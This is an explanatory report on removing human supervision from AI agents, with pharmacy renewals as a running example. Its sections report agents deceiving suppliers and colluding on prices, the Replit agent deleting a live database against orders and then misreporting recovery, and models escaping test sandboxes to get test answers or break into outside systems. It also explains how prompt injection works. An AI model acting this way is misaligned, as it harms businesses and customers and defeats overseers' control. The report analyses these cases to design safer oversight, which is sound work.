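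Each model starts with $500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages over six runs, which the last column compares with Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000:

| Model | Final balance | Share of human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
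| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

Scores have risen quickly. Futurism reported a balance of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and by September the best score was nearly double that. But Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5, although with six runs the difference may be partly luck. The human figure is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, so it is a rough guide to how much more the models could earn.

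Scoring in dollars also rewards conduct that no real business should accept. Andon Labs found that all three newly tested models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms the suppliers had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The three models didn't collude when they competed with each other.

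Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a different outcome in an earlier contest, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler, although its job was to run a vending machine. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said it is unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment. If they do, they might behave better in a real business, or worse in one that they mistake for a simulation.

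### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-checkout shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling metal cubes for much less than they had cost. Claude also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required the agent to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but they were more realistic.

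Adding a second agent as a manager helped less. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

People still had to step in. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shop agent offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a guard, which was below California's minimum wage and outside the agent's authority. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and approved purchases, so the agents did not improve profits on their own.

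Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent based on Claude received $100,000, a company credit card and human employees to manage. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times report. The agent had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. It had also posted an employee's salary where her colleagues could read it.

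A Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in April 2026, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini, had similar problems. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late to get any. An Andon Labs employee suggested that past orders had dropped out of the agent's context window. By mid-May the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as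 the café took in.

These losses don't measure the agents' competence precisely. Many new shops lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs didn't open a matching shop with a human in charge. The San Francisco shop's rent is $7,500 a month, so if the agent pays it from its budget, rent accounts for almost half the loss. The agents' individual mistakes are better evidence of their competence. An agent that closes a shop by approving everyone's leave has followed a reasonable habit when it no longer made sense, and a renewal agent could make the same mistake by renewing a routine dose that no longer suits the patient.

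### The people behind Muse's phone calls

A supplier's success rate can include work that people did. In September 2026, Meta let its new personal agent, Muse, hand phone calls to human contractors. CNA's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent Muse*, a Reuters story based on internal company posts, reports that Meta turned this feature on for half its employees as a test. Users ask Muse to call businesses for errands such as booking a haircut or checking whether a product is in stock.

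Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* cites an employee who reported that an insurance company kept hanging up when it recognised an AI caller. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* quotes a Meta vice-president who wrote that human callers could bring the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. She said only that the AI's rate was lower, so the size of the gap is unknown.

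Employees objected that contractors might hear private information, and the vice-president replied that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. A Meta spokesperson said that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the test was meant to help the company add protections before any public release.

Google had relied on people in the same way. In 2019 it said that a person started about a quarter of the calls made by Duplex, its telephone booking system. People also had to intervene in 15% of the calls that the AI started, so the AI completed about 64% of all calls without human help.

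Some of these failures have little to do with the model's intelligence. A more capable model won't help if the other side refuses to talk to machines, and even Meta's human callers failed on 2% to 5% of calls. But whoever relies on the agent still needs to know how often it succeeds without human help. If the clinics' supplier reported that 98% of renewals went smoothly, the managers should ask how many of those a person had completed.

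### When an agent becomes part of the control system

Engineers have started to consider using agents to repair online services. Boris Tane, who founded a company based on the idea, argues that agents should respond first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Hochstein (2026) replies in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that an agent in this role is a control system, because it acts on a running system to keep it working properly.

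A control system has to be complex to cope with many different conditions. AI agents are complex enough to handle problems that simpler automation can't, but that complexity also makes their behaviour hard for people to predict. Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but then to meet one that is too difficult for them and make it worse with attempted repairs instead of calling for help. The engineers who step in will have to understand the original fault, the effects of every failed repair, and agents that may still be making changes. He doubts that better models will solve this, because he expects their behaviour to become more complex without becoming more like a person's.

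The best-known illustration, retold by Futurism, comes from a guest article in VentureBeat by Sayali Patil, an infrastructure engineer who has worked at Cisco and Splunk. An agent detected that one service was responding slowly and restarted the group of servers running it. The agent had no information about the rest of the system, where three other services were handling peak traffic, a shared pool of database connections was 87% full and a database was rebuilding an index. When the service came back, the waiting requests hit it all at once and the trouble spread. In another version, Patil (2026) adds that the agent was permitted to restart the servers and that the platform reported a successful repair after three seconds.

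Patil writes that she has watched this kind of failure happen, but she doesn't name a company or give a date, so others can't check the details. Similar failures in ordinary automation make her account believable. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in which a change of permissions produced duplicate database results. One program correctly turned them into a valid but oversized file, and another correctly rejected the file for exceeding its size limit. No AI agent was involved, so the problem is older than agents, though agents can take a wider range of actions than those programs.

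Hochstein's argument is a forecast and doesn't show that agents would do more harm than good. Suppose an agent fixes 95 out of 100 incidents and saves 40 minutes on each, or about 63 hours. If it turns one of the other five into an outage that lasts three days longer, it loses 72 hours, more than the whole gain. The case for the agent then depends on how often rare disasters happen, which a record of ordinary repairs can't establish.

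Patil recommends checking live measures of the system's spare capacity before each action. If there is too little, the agent has to wait or call a person. A limit on repair attempts would address Hochstein's concern more directly, since an agent that has to stop after one failed repair leaves the engineers with less to sort out.

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

In the examples so far, only the staff who wanted cheap metal cubes were trying to defeat the agent. Prompt injection is text written to make an agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions instead of its owner's. The text might be in an email, on a web page or, in the clinics, in a message that a patient adds to his own file.

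The difficulty arises because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it has to process as a single sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to treat them differently, but this only makes the model more likely to respect the labels and doesn't guarantee that it will. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the software never runs a name typed into a form as a command, but current language models have no equivalent barrier.

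The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, either. If a doctor has written that a patient must stop taking a drug, the renewal agent has to act on it. So the agent has to judge who wrote each passage and what authority that person has, and an attacker can try to mislead it. A separate classifier can block many attacks, but it also learns from examples and can miss new kinds of attack.

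Persistence makes the problem worse, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who sends 3,000 messages has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, reported that in one test about one attack in 20 succeeded with a single attempt, and about one in three with ten. Newer models may resist better, but single-attempt success rates will understate the risk from anyone who can keep trying.

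People can also manipulate an agent without hidden text. In Project Vend, an employee told the shop agent, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a certain name for the new manager agent. The shop agent accepted the claim, then confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that another employee was now the company's chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from training them to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop agent, and they found more ways to get free goods.

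Since the clinics can't rule out a successful attack, they should limit what one can achieve. One model could read patients' messages and fill in a fixed form with the drug, the dose and the date. The agent that decides renewals would see only the form. An attacker might still get a false dose into the form, but couldn't add an instruction to send opioids to a new address. But a real warning may not fit the form either. If a patient writes that his tablets make him faint, the form needs a field for that or an option to send his message to a pharmacist.

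### Going beyond the assigned job

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones. An agent without access to a live database can't delete it, even if it ignores instructions.

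In 2026, several AI agents being tested went beyond their developers' systems. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists the cases that companies and researchers disclosed within about three weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to live systems at other organisations. One of these incidents had gone unnoticed for months.

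On 5 August, Meta reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had used false online identities to try to persuade a software developer to approve harmful code. A few days later, researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had left its test environment to look up answers.

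According to TechTarget, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to an internal test. The intrusion served the task OpenAI had set, so a monitor that checked only for hostile goals might have missed it.

This happened partly because the tests were badly set up. TechTarget reports that in several cases the models exploited an unintended opening, such as an internet connection or a configuration error. Many of the tests were also security tests, where the model's task is to break into something, so they don't show how often an agent doing office work would attack an outside company.

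This is a reasonable defence of the models' motives, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use them unsupervised. A configuration error explains how a model could reach an outside system, but not why it used that access. Ordinary businesses also make configuration errors, and they usually have fewer security specialists than an AI company. If an agent stays within its limits only when every barrier is in place, its owner has to show that the barriers are reliable.

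Greater capability can make these failures more costly. A weak agent that tries to exceed its authority usually gets stuck, whereas a strong one may find a way through. The rate of successful violations is:

chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

A new model is safer than its predecessor only if its attempts to exceed its scope fall by a larger factor than their success rate rises. Suppose one agent makes such an attempt in two jobs out of 1,000 and gets past the controls 5% of the time, which gives one violation in 10,000 jobs. If a more capable successor tries half as often but succeeds 80% of the time, it commits eight violations in 10,000 jobs, and each could do more damage. Greater capability may also help a model understand its limits, and newer models did break fewer rules in Rabanser and colleagues' tests.

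The clinics could measure attempted violations as well as successful ones. They would give the renewal agent an account that can open only the records of patients with a pending request, and log every refused attempt to open anything else. If the agent tried to exceed its scope once in 1,000 decisions, the log would show about 30 attempts in a month, even if every one failed. Without the log, the managers would see no violations and might conclude that the agent had never tried.

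## Removing supervision in stages, and where it has been done

Good results on every test so far would still not justify ending the pharmacists' supervision at the invented clinics all at once. The managers can instead reduce it in steps, with each step adding a little risk and providing evidence for the next. Waymo has done this with driverless taxis, and a company in Utah has started to do it with real prescription renewals. A test for diabetic eye disease went into use without a clinician interpreting the results after a single trial.

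### The stages

The managers first write down the operating limits, the conditions and kinds of case in which the agent may act alone. These might cover adults on a stable dose of one of 60 listed drugs, with a recent blood test and no hospital stay in the past three months. A fixed program should check these conditions, because an agent that misreads a record could also misjudge whether the record falls within its limits.

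Software can limit an agent's actions too. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which agents run scientific computing jobs. Each agent works under a named user's account with only that user's rights, and the platform has approval controls for actions that change anything.

The clinics could then proceed as follows:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence that justifies moving on |
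|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | Decides old renewals in a test system | It meets the error limit and stays within its permissions |
| Shadow running | Decides live cases beside the pharmacists, without effect | 30,000 decisions without a serious error, and no more errors overall than the pharmacists make |
| Approval | Drafts decisions for a pharmacist to approve | Its drafts still meet the limit, and the pharmacists catch planted errors |
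| Full audit | Acts at once, and pharmacists review every decision the same day | Live errors are no more common than errors in the drafts, and staff reverse them in time |
| Low stakes, alone | Acts on reversible, low-cost cases, with sample audits | Audits, complaints and hospital records show no extra harm |
| Extension | Takes on larger or riskier cases | Fresh evidence for each new kind of case |

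Shadow running can also measure the pharmacists' errors if they decide without seeing the agent's answers. A panel of doctors can then judge the cases on which the two differ and count the errors on each side. If they differ on 2% of 30,000 renewals, the panel has 600 cases to judge, or about 20 hours of work. The panel also needs to judge a random sample of the cases on which they agree, since both may be wrong. Shadow running can't show how patients would react to the agent's decisions, because those decisions never reach them.

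Once pharmacists start approving the agent's drafts, the managers should count errors in the drafts rather than in the approved renewals, which reflect the work of both the agent and the pharmacist. Pharmacists may make fewer corrections because the agent has improved or because they have stopped reading the drafts. To help tell which, the managers can plant errors in some drafts and check whether the pharmacists catch them.

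At the full-audit stage, the agent already renews prescriptions unsupervised, so same-day review protects patients only if staff can cancel a wrong renewal in time. That is one reason to start with renewals such as a month's supply of a hay fever drug.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, goes further and would require every autonomous action to be authorised, audited and reversible. The book is conceptual and reports no measurements. Its rule suits computer systems, where operators can often restore an earlier state, but in medicine it would permanently prevent AI from making many important decisions without supervision. The clinics could allow some irreversible decisions if they required a much lower failure rate for those decisions.

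Larger payments require more evidence before supervision is removed. Suppose a shop lets an agent approve $50 refunds and tolerates one wrong refund in 1,000, an average loss of five cents per decision. To keep the same average loss on $500 refunds, the agent could make only one error in 10,000. By the rule of three, the shop would need to see 30,000 decisions without an error instead of 3,000. These would have to be $500 refunds, because people who commit fraud may behave differently when more money is available.

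The agent goes back to shadow running whenever it gets a new model or a major change to its instructions. The clinics can keep the old version in service while the new one builds its own record.

### When to withdraw permission

Before the managers grant the agent permission, they should decide what would make them revoke it, because later they will have savings to protect and each error will seem to have its own explanation.

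At the clinics' limit of one serious error in 10,000, the agent would make an average of three every 30 days. Suppose the managers suspend it if staff find eight or more in 30 days. If errors occur independently, an agent at the limit would reach eight by chance in 1.2% of months, or about once in seven years. But if its true error rate doubled, it would reach eight in only 26% of months, so it would run for about four months on average and make more than 20 serious errors before the managers suspended it.

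A lower alarm catches more problems but suspends a sound agent more often:

| Serious errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm at the limit | Chance if the rate doubles | Chance if the rate quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 30 days | 18% | 71% | 99% |
| 6 in 30 days | 8% | 55% | 98% |
| 8 in 30 days | 1.2% | 26% | 91% |

Two alarms would work better than one. After five errors, staff could go back to reviewing every decision the same day while they investigate, and after eight they could stop the agent. A false alarm at five would create some extra work but wouldn't interrupt anyone's treatment.

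These chances assume that staff find every serious error. If staff relied on an audit of 5% of decisions, the agent would have to make about 160 serious errors in a month, more than 50 times the limit, for them to typically find eight. The managers therefore have to base the alarm threshold on the number of errors they expect staff to find.

Deaths need a separate rule. At the clinics' limit of one fatal error in a million renewals, the chance of one occurring in a given month is only 3%, so a single fatal error is reason enough to stop the agent. The managers can also act on warnings that come before harm, such as a sudden rise in deferrals, a planted error that every checker misses, or an attempt to open records outside the agent's permissions.

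Withdrawal works only if people can take over more than 33 hours of work a day, and pharmacists who haven't decided a renewal for a year may be slow or out of practice. The clinics could have them keep deciding a small, random share of cases, which would preserve their skills and keep the human baseline up to date.

### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to IIHS, it then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. The cars can drive without human supervision only under certain conditions, so each new city extends those limits.

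By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rate with a human rate based on police-reported crashes in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% figure implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

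Two peer-reviewed comparisons support these figures. The first, by Kusano and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% lower rate of crashes with reported injuries, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo researchers worked on both papers, so an outside check is valuable.

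IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in July 2026. It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher. A good average across cities is therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars will be in a new one. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

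Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it matches human drivers. But Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't establish a separate death rate. The evidence on injuries is much stronger.

The cars still get some human help. When a car meets a confusing scene, it can request advice from a remote worker while continuing to control its own driving. This form of deferral depends on enough people being available. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. By Waymo's account, its cars sent so many requests for confirmation that replies were delayed, which added to congestion, and the company suspended its service.

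The hypothetical renewal agent could fail in the same way. It might normally pass 50 cases a day to doctors, but if the laboratory database went down, it could pass on all 1,000. A fallback that is safe for one case can be unsafe when every copy of an agent uses it at once.

In the same month, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo reported no injuries from these incidents, so the problem did not show up in injury statistics. The clinics should therefore count broken rules as well as harm, to catch dangerous behavior that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

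### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first device of its kind to give a screening result without a clinician also having to read the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice take the photographs. If the software finds more than mild disease, the patient sees an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient repeats the test in a year.

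Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. Before the trial, they set targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears).

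Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected it in 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). After adjusting for how they recruited patients, the researchers put sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%. The software gave no result for about 4% of patients.

The trial amounted to shadow running, with a fixed version of the software, a reference answer for every patient and pass marks chosen in advance. The software could go into use after a trial of fewer than 1,000 patients because the FDA didn't require an error rate as low as one in 10,000. It missed 25 of the 198 patients with disease, or about one in eight.

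That rate would be intolerable for fatal overdoses, but it is easier to accept for missed cases of eye disease, because the disease usually develops slowly, the patient should have another test within a year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have had no eye examination. The last reason applies only if the test reaches those people. A patient who skips a specialist's examination because the software has cleared her could be worse off.

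### Doctronic and prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic is the closest real counterpart to the invented clinics. The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension. The system may renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or supply controlled drugs.

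A patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system compares the photo with pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it must pass her to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in all, not the stricter requirement of 250 prescriptions for each class of drug reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

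These numbers are enough to expose common faults but not rare ones. Even if none of the 250 decisions in the first phase contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. If there were none in all 1,250 decisions, the rate could still be as high as about 0.24%, which is 24 times the invented clinics' limit. The reviews also average fewer than seven patients per drug, and the drugs range from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban, where errors have very different consequences.

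The agreement names measures such as how often doctors and the system agree, but it sets no thresholds for moving to the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states only that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety". The state can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, but it has published no threshold that would trigger cancellation.

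Results for the first five months came out in May 2026. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It flagged the remaining cases as needing more information or a closer check, and doctors considered 31% of these flags excessive. At these rates, every 1,000 requests would produce about 65 recommended renewals that doctors disagreed with and 87 referrals they considered unnecessary.

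Most of those disagreements were probably not serious errors. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself, using a published scale, rated the disagreements so far between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office added that an outside security test had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

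The agreement rate is weak evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. Automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate, because the doctors were reviewing the system's recommendations. A stage of shadow running, with doctors deciding first, would have shown how often two doctors disagree. If they also disagree in 9% of cases, the system's result looks much better.

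Doctors' organisations objected to both the system and how the pilot began. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the concern about present safety, but whether 250 patients are enough to end it remains unsettled. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

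In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, Origo reported that doctors still had to approve every renewal. The pilot therefore illustrates a plan for removing supervision, but it isn't yet evidence that an AI system can renew prescriptions safely without it.

Utah has since changed parts of its approach. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot that prescribes eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly afterwards, then check at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the pilot began, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The state also approved a second renewal pilot, run by August AI, which must get written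 permission from regulators before reducing human oversight. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that this pilot covers only stable adults and must screen them for suicide risk.

### What the three cases have in common

In all three cases, someone defined a narrow job and a way to judge it:

| | Waymo | IDx-DR | Doctronic | General office agent |
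|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Driving in chosen cities | One eye disease | Renewals of listed drugs | Whatever the user assigns |
| Measurable outcome | Crashes per mile | Match with a reading centre | Agreement with doctors | Different for each task, sometimes none |
| Human baseline | Local drivers' crash rates | Specialist readings | Reviewing doctors' decisions | Rarely available |
| Fallback | Stop or ask a remote worker | Send the patient to a specialist | Pass the case to a doctor | Safe for some tasks only |
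| Who answers for harm | Waymo | The manufacturer | Doctronic | Often unclear |

The quality of the evidence varies widely. Waymo can count injuries, the harm people want to avoid. IDx-DR's trial compared the software's results with a more reliable diagnosis, but didn't follow patients to see who lost their sight. Doctronic's published results show only whether its doctors agreed with the system, so they could miss a harmful prescription renewal that both considered safe.

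Liability gives the operator a reason to find errors before patients or passengers do. IDx-DR's maker accepts responsibility for its diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and its agreement with Utah leaves patients free to sue. An insurer can raise the price or withdraw cover if claims increase, which is another check on the system. But insurance pays after the harm has happened, so it can't replace a failure limit.

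A general agent takes on whatever work its user assigns, so it has no single outcome to measure and no single group of people to compare it with. It may also lack a safe fallback, since stopping halfway through a bank transfer can be worse than finishing it.

A business can supply most of what is missing by giving a general model one job. The model inside the renewal agent may also be able to write poetry and book flights, but the clinics need evidence only about renewals. They would have to repeat the process before letting the same model order stock.

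### What the law requires

The two main EU rules on human oversight don't set a failure rate below which a system may run unsupervised. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and the system's level of autonomy.

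Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The clinics could argue that a stop button and daily audits are effective oversight of low-risk renewals, but the argument would be much weaker for a drug that can kill within hours.

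These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human review and contest the result.

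The conditions are stricter for health data. If the invented clinics were in the EU, they would probably need each patient's explicit consent, unless a law permitted the renewals for reasons of substantial public interest. They would also need staff to review contested decisions. The renewals would still count as automated decisions if a pharmacist signed each one without reading it, because European data protection regulators require human involvement to be meaningful. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

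In the United States, laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, so Utah had to make an exception. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The exception applies only in Utah. The FDA had taken no position when the pilot began, and it told reporters that the matter was outside its remit, although it had authorised IDx-DR as a medical device.

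### How much autonomy organisations now grant

Most organisations still keep people involved, but agents are doing a growing share of work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated from customers' use of the company's models that 80% of actions through tools came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

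New Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Anthropic has since made automatic screening the default in Claude Code, so people may now approve even fewer steps. The study used a Claude model to classify the actions, and Anthropic couldn't always see what customers did outside its service. A person counted as "involved in some way" may also have only written the original request.

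An independent survey found a larger shift in computer networking. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports that Bob Laliberte, an analyst at theCUBE Research, asked 330 IT professionals in May 2026 how they used AI in network decisions. About 28.5% let it act autonomously, and 60% had a person trigger the actions it recommended. In his earlier surveys, about 20% allowed autonomous action, and about 60% used AI only for recommendations.

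Almost 60% of respondents named trust, or the time needed to test the technology, as the biggest barrier to autonomous action. Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that companies will eventually want to remove people because they slow everything down. Jonathan Lebert of the consultancy Booz Allen wrote to TechTarget that companies can benefit without full autonomy and gain most today from using AI to support decisions.

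Neither source shows how much autonomy organisations grant in high-stakes work. Laliberte's categories don't distinguish an agent that restarts an office printer from one that reroutes a hospital's network. Both sources also describe what people allow, which may differ from what the evidence justifies.

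## Why engineers disagree about how close such systems are

Engineers who have seen the same test results disagree about how soon an agent could safely make decisions like those in the invented clinics without supervision. They dispute whether reliability rises with capability, whether benchmark scores predict performance at work, and whether language models are the right kind of system. They also mean different things by "close".

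### What each further nine costs

An agent needs four nines of reliability, or 99.99%, to meet the clinics' limit of one serious error in 10,000 renewals. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls progress toward such reliability a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he argued that each nine takes as much work as the one before, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the start.

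Karpathy took a faultless ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the product was nearly ready. His team at Tesla then gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, an agent that makes a serious error in one renewal out of 100 would need another three to five years to reach the clinics' limit. Karpathy says progress is slow because real use keeps exposing new kinds of behaviour that need fixing.

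His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that self-driving teams spent much of that time teaching software to perceive the road and handle surprises with common sense. Language models already have some of this understanding, so moving one into a new field might be more like taking a finished driverless car to another city. Karpathy doubted that the models already have that much of it, because they still have many gaps. He accepted that software can spread much faster than cars, but that affects how quickly people adopt agents, not how often the agents fail.

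The optimistic case starts from time horizons, the lengths of task that a model can complete at given success rates. If each generation of models has a lower hazard rate (the chance of failing per unit of task time) and the success curve keeps its shape, the horizon grows by the same factor at every success rate, so the 99.99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does. On Ord's constant-hazard curve, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. It takes 3.3 doublings to recover the original horizon, or about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months. On the Weibull curve he later accepted, it takes about 20 months.

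Both arguments therefore imply that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time, and the Weibull estimate of that time matches the faster end of Karpathy's experience at Tesla. The disagreement is over whether the curve keeps its shape. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Rabanser on the reliability study, have some evidence that the shape changes, because the models they tested became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

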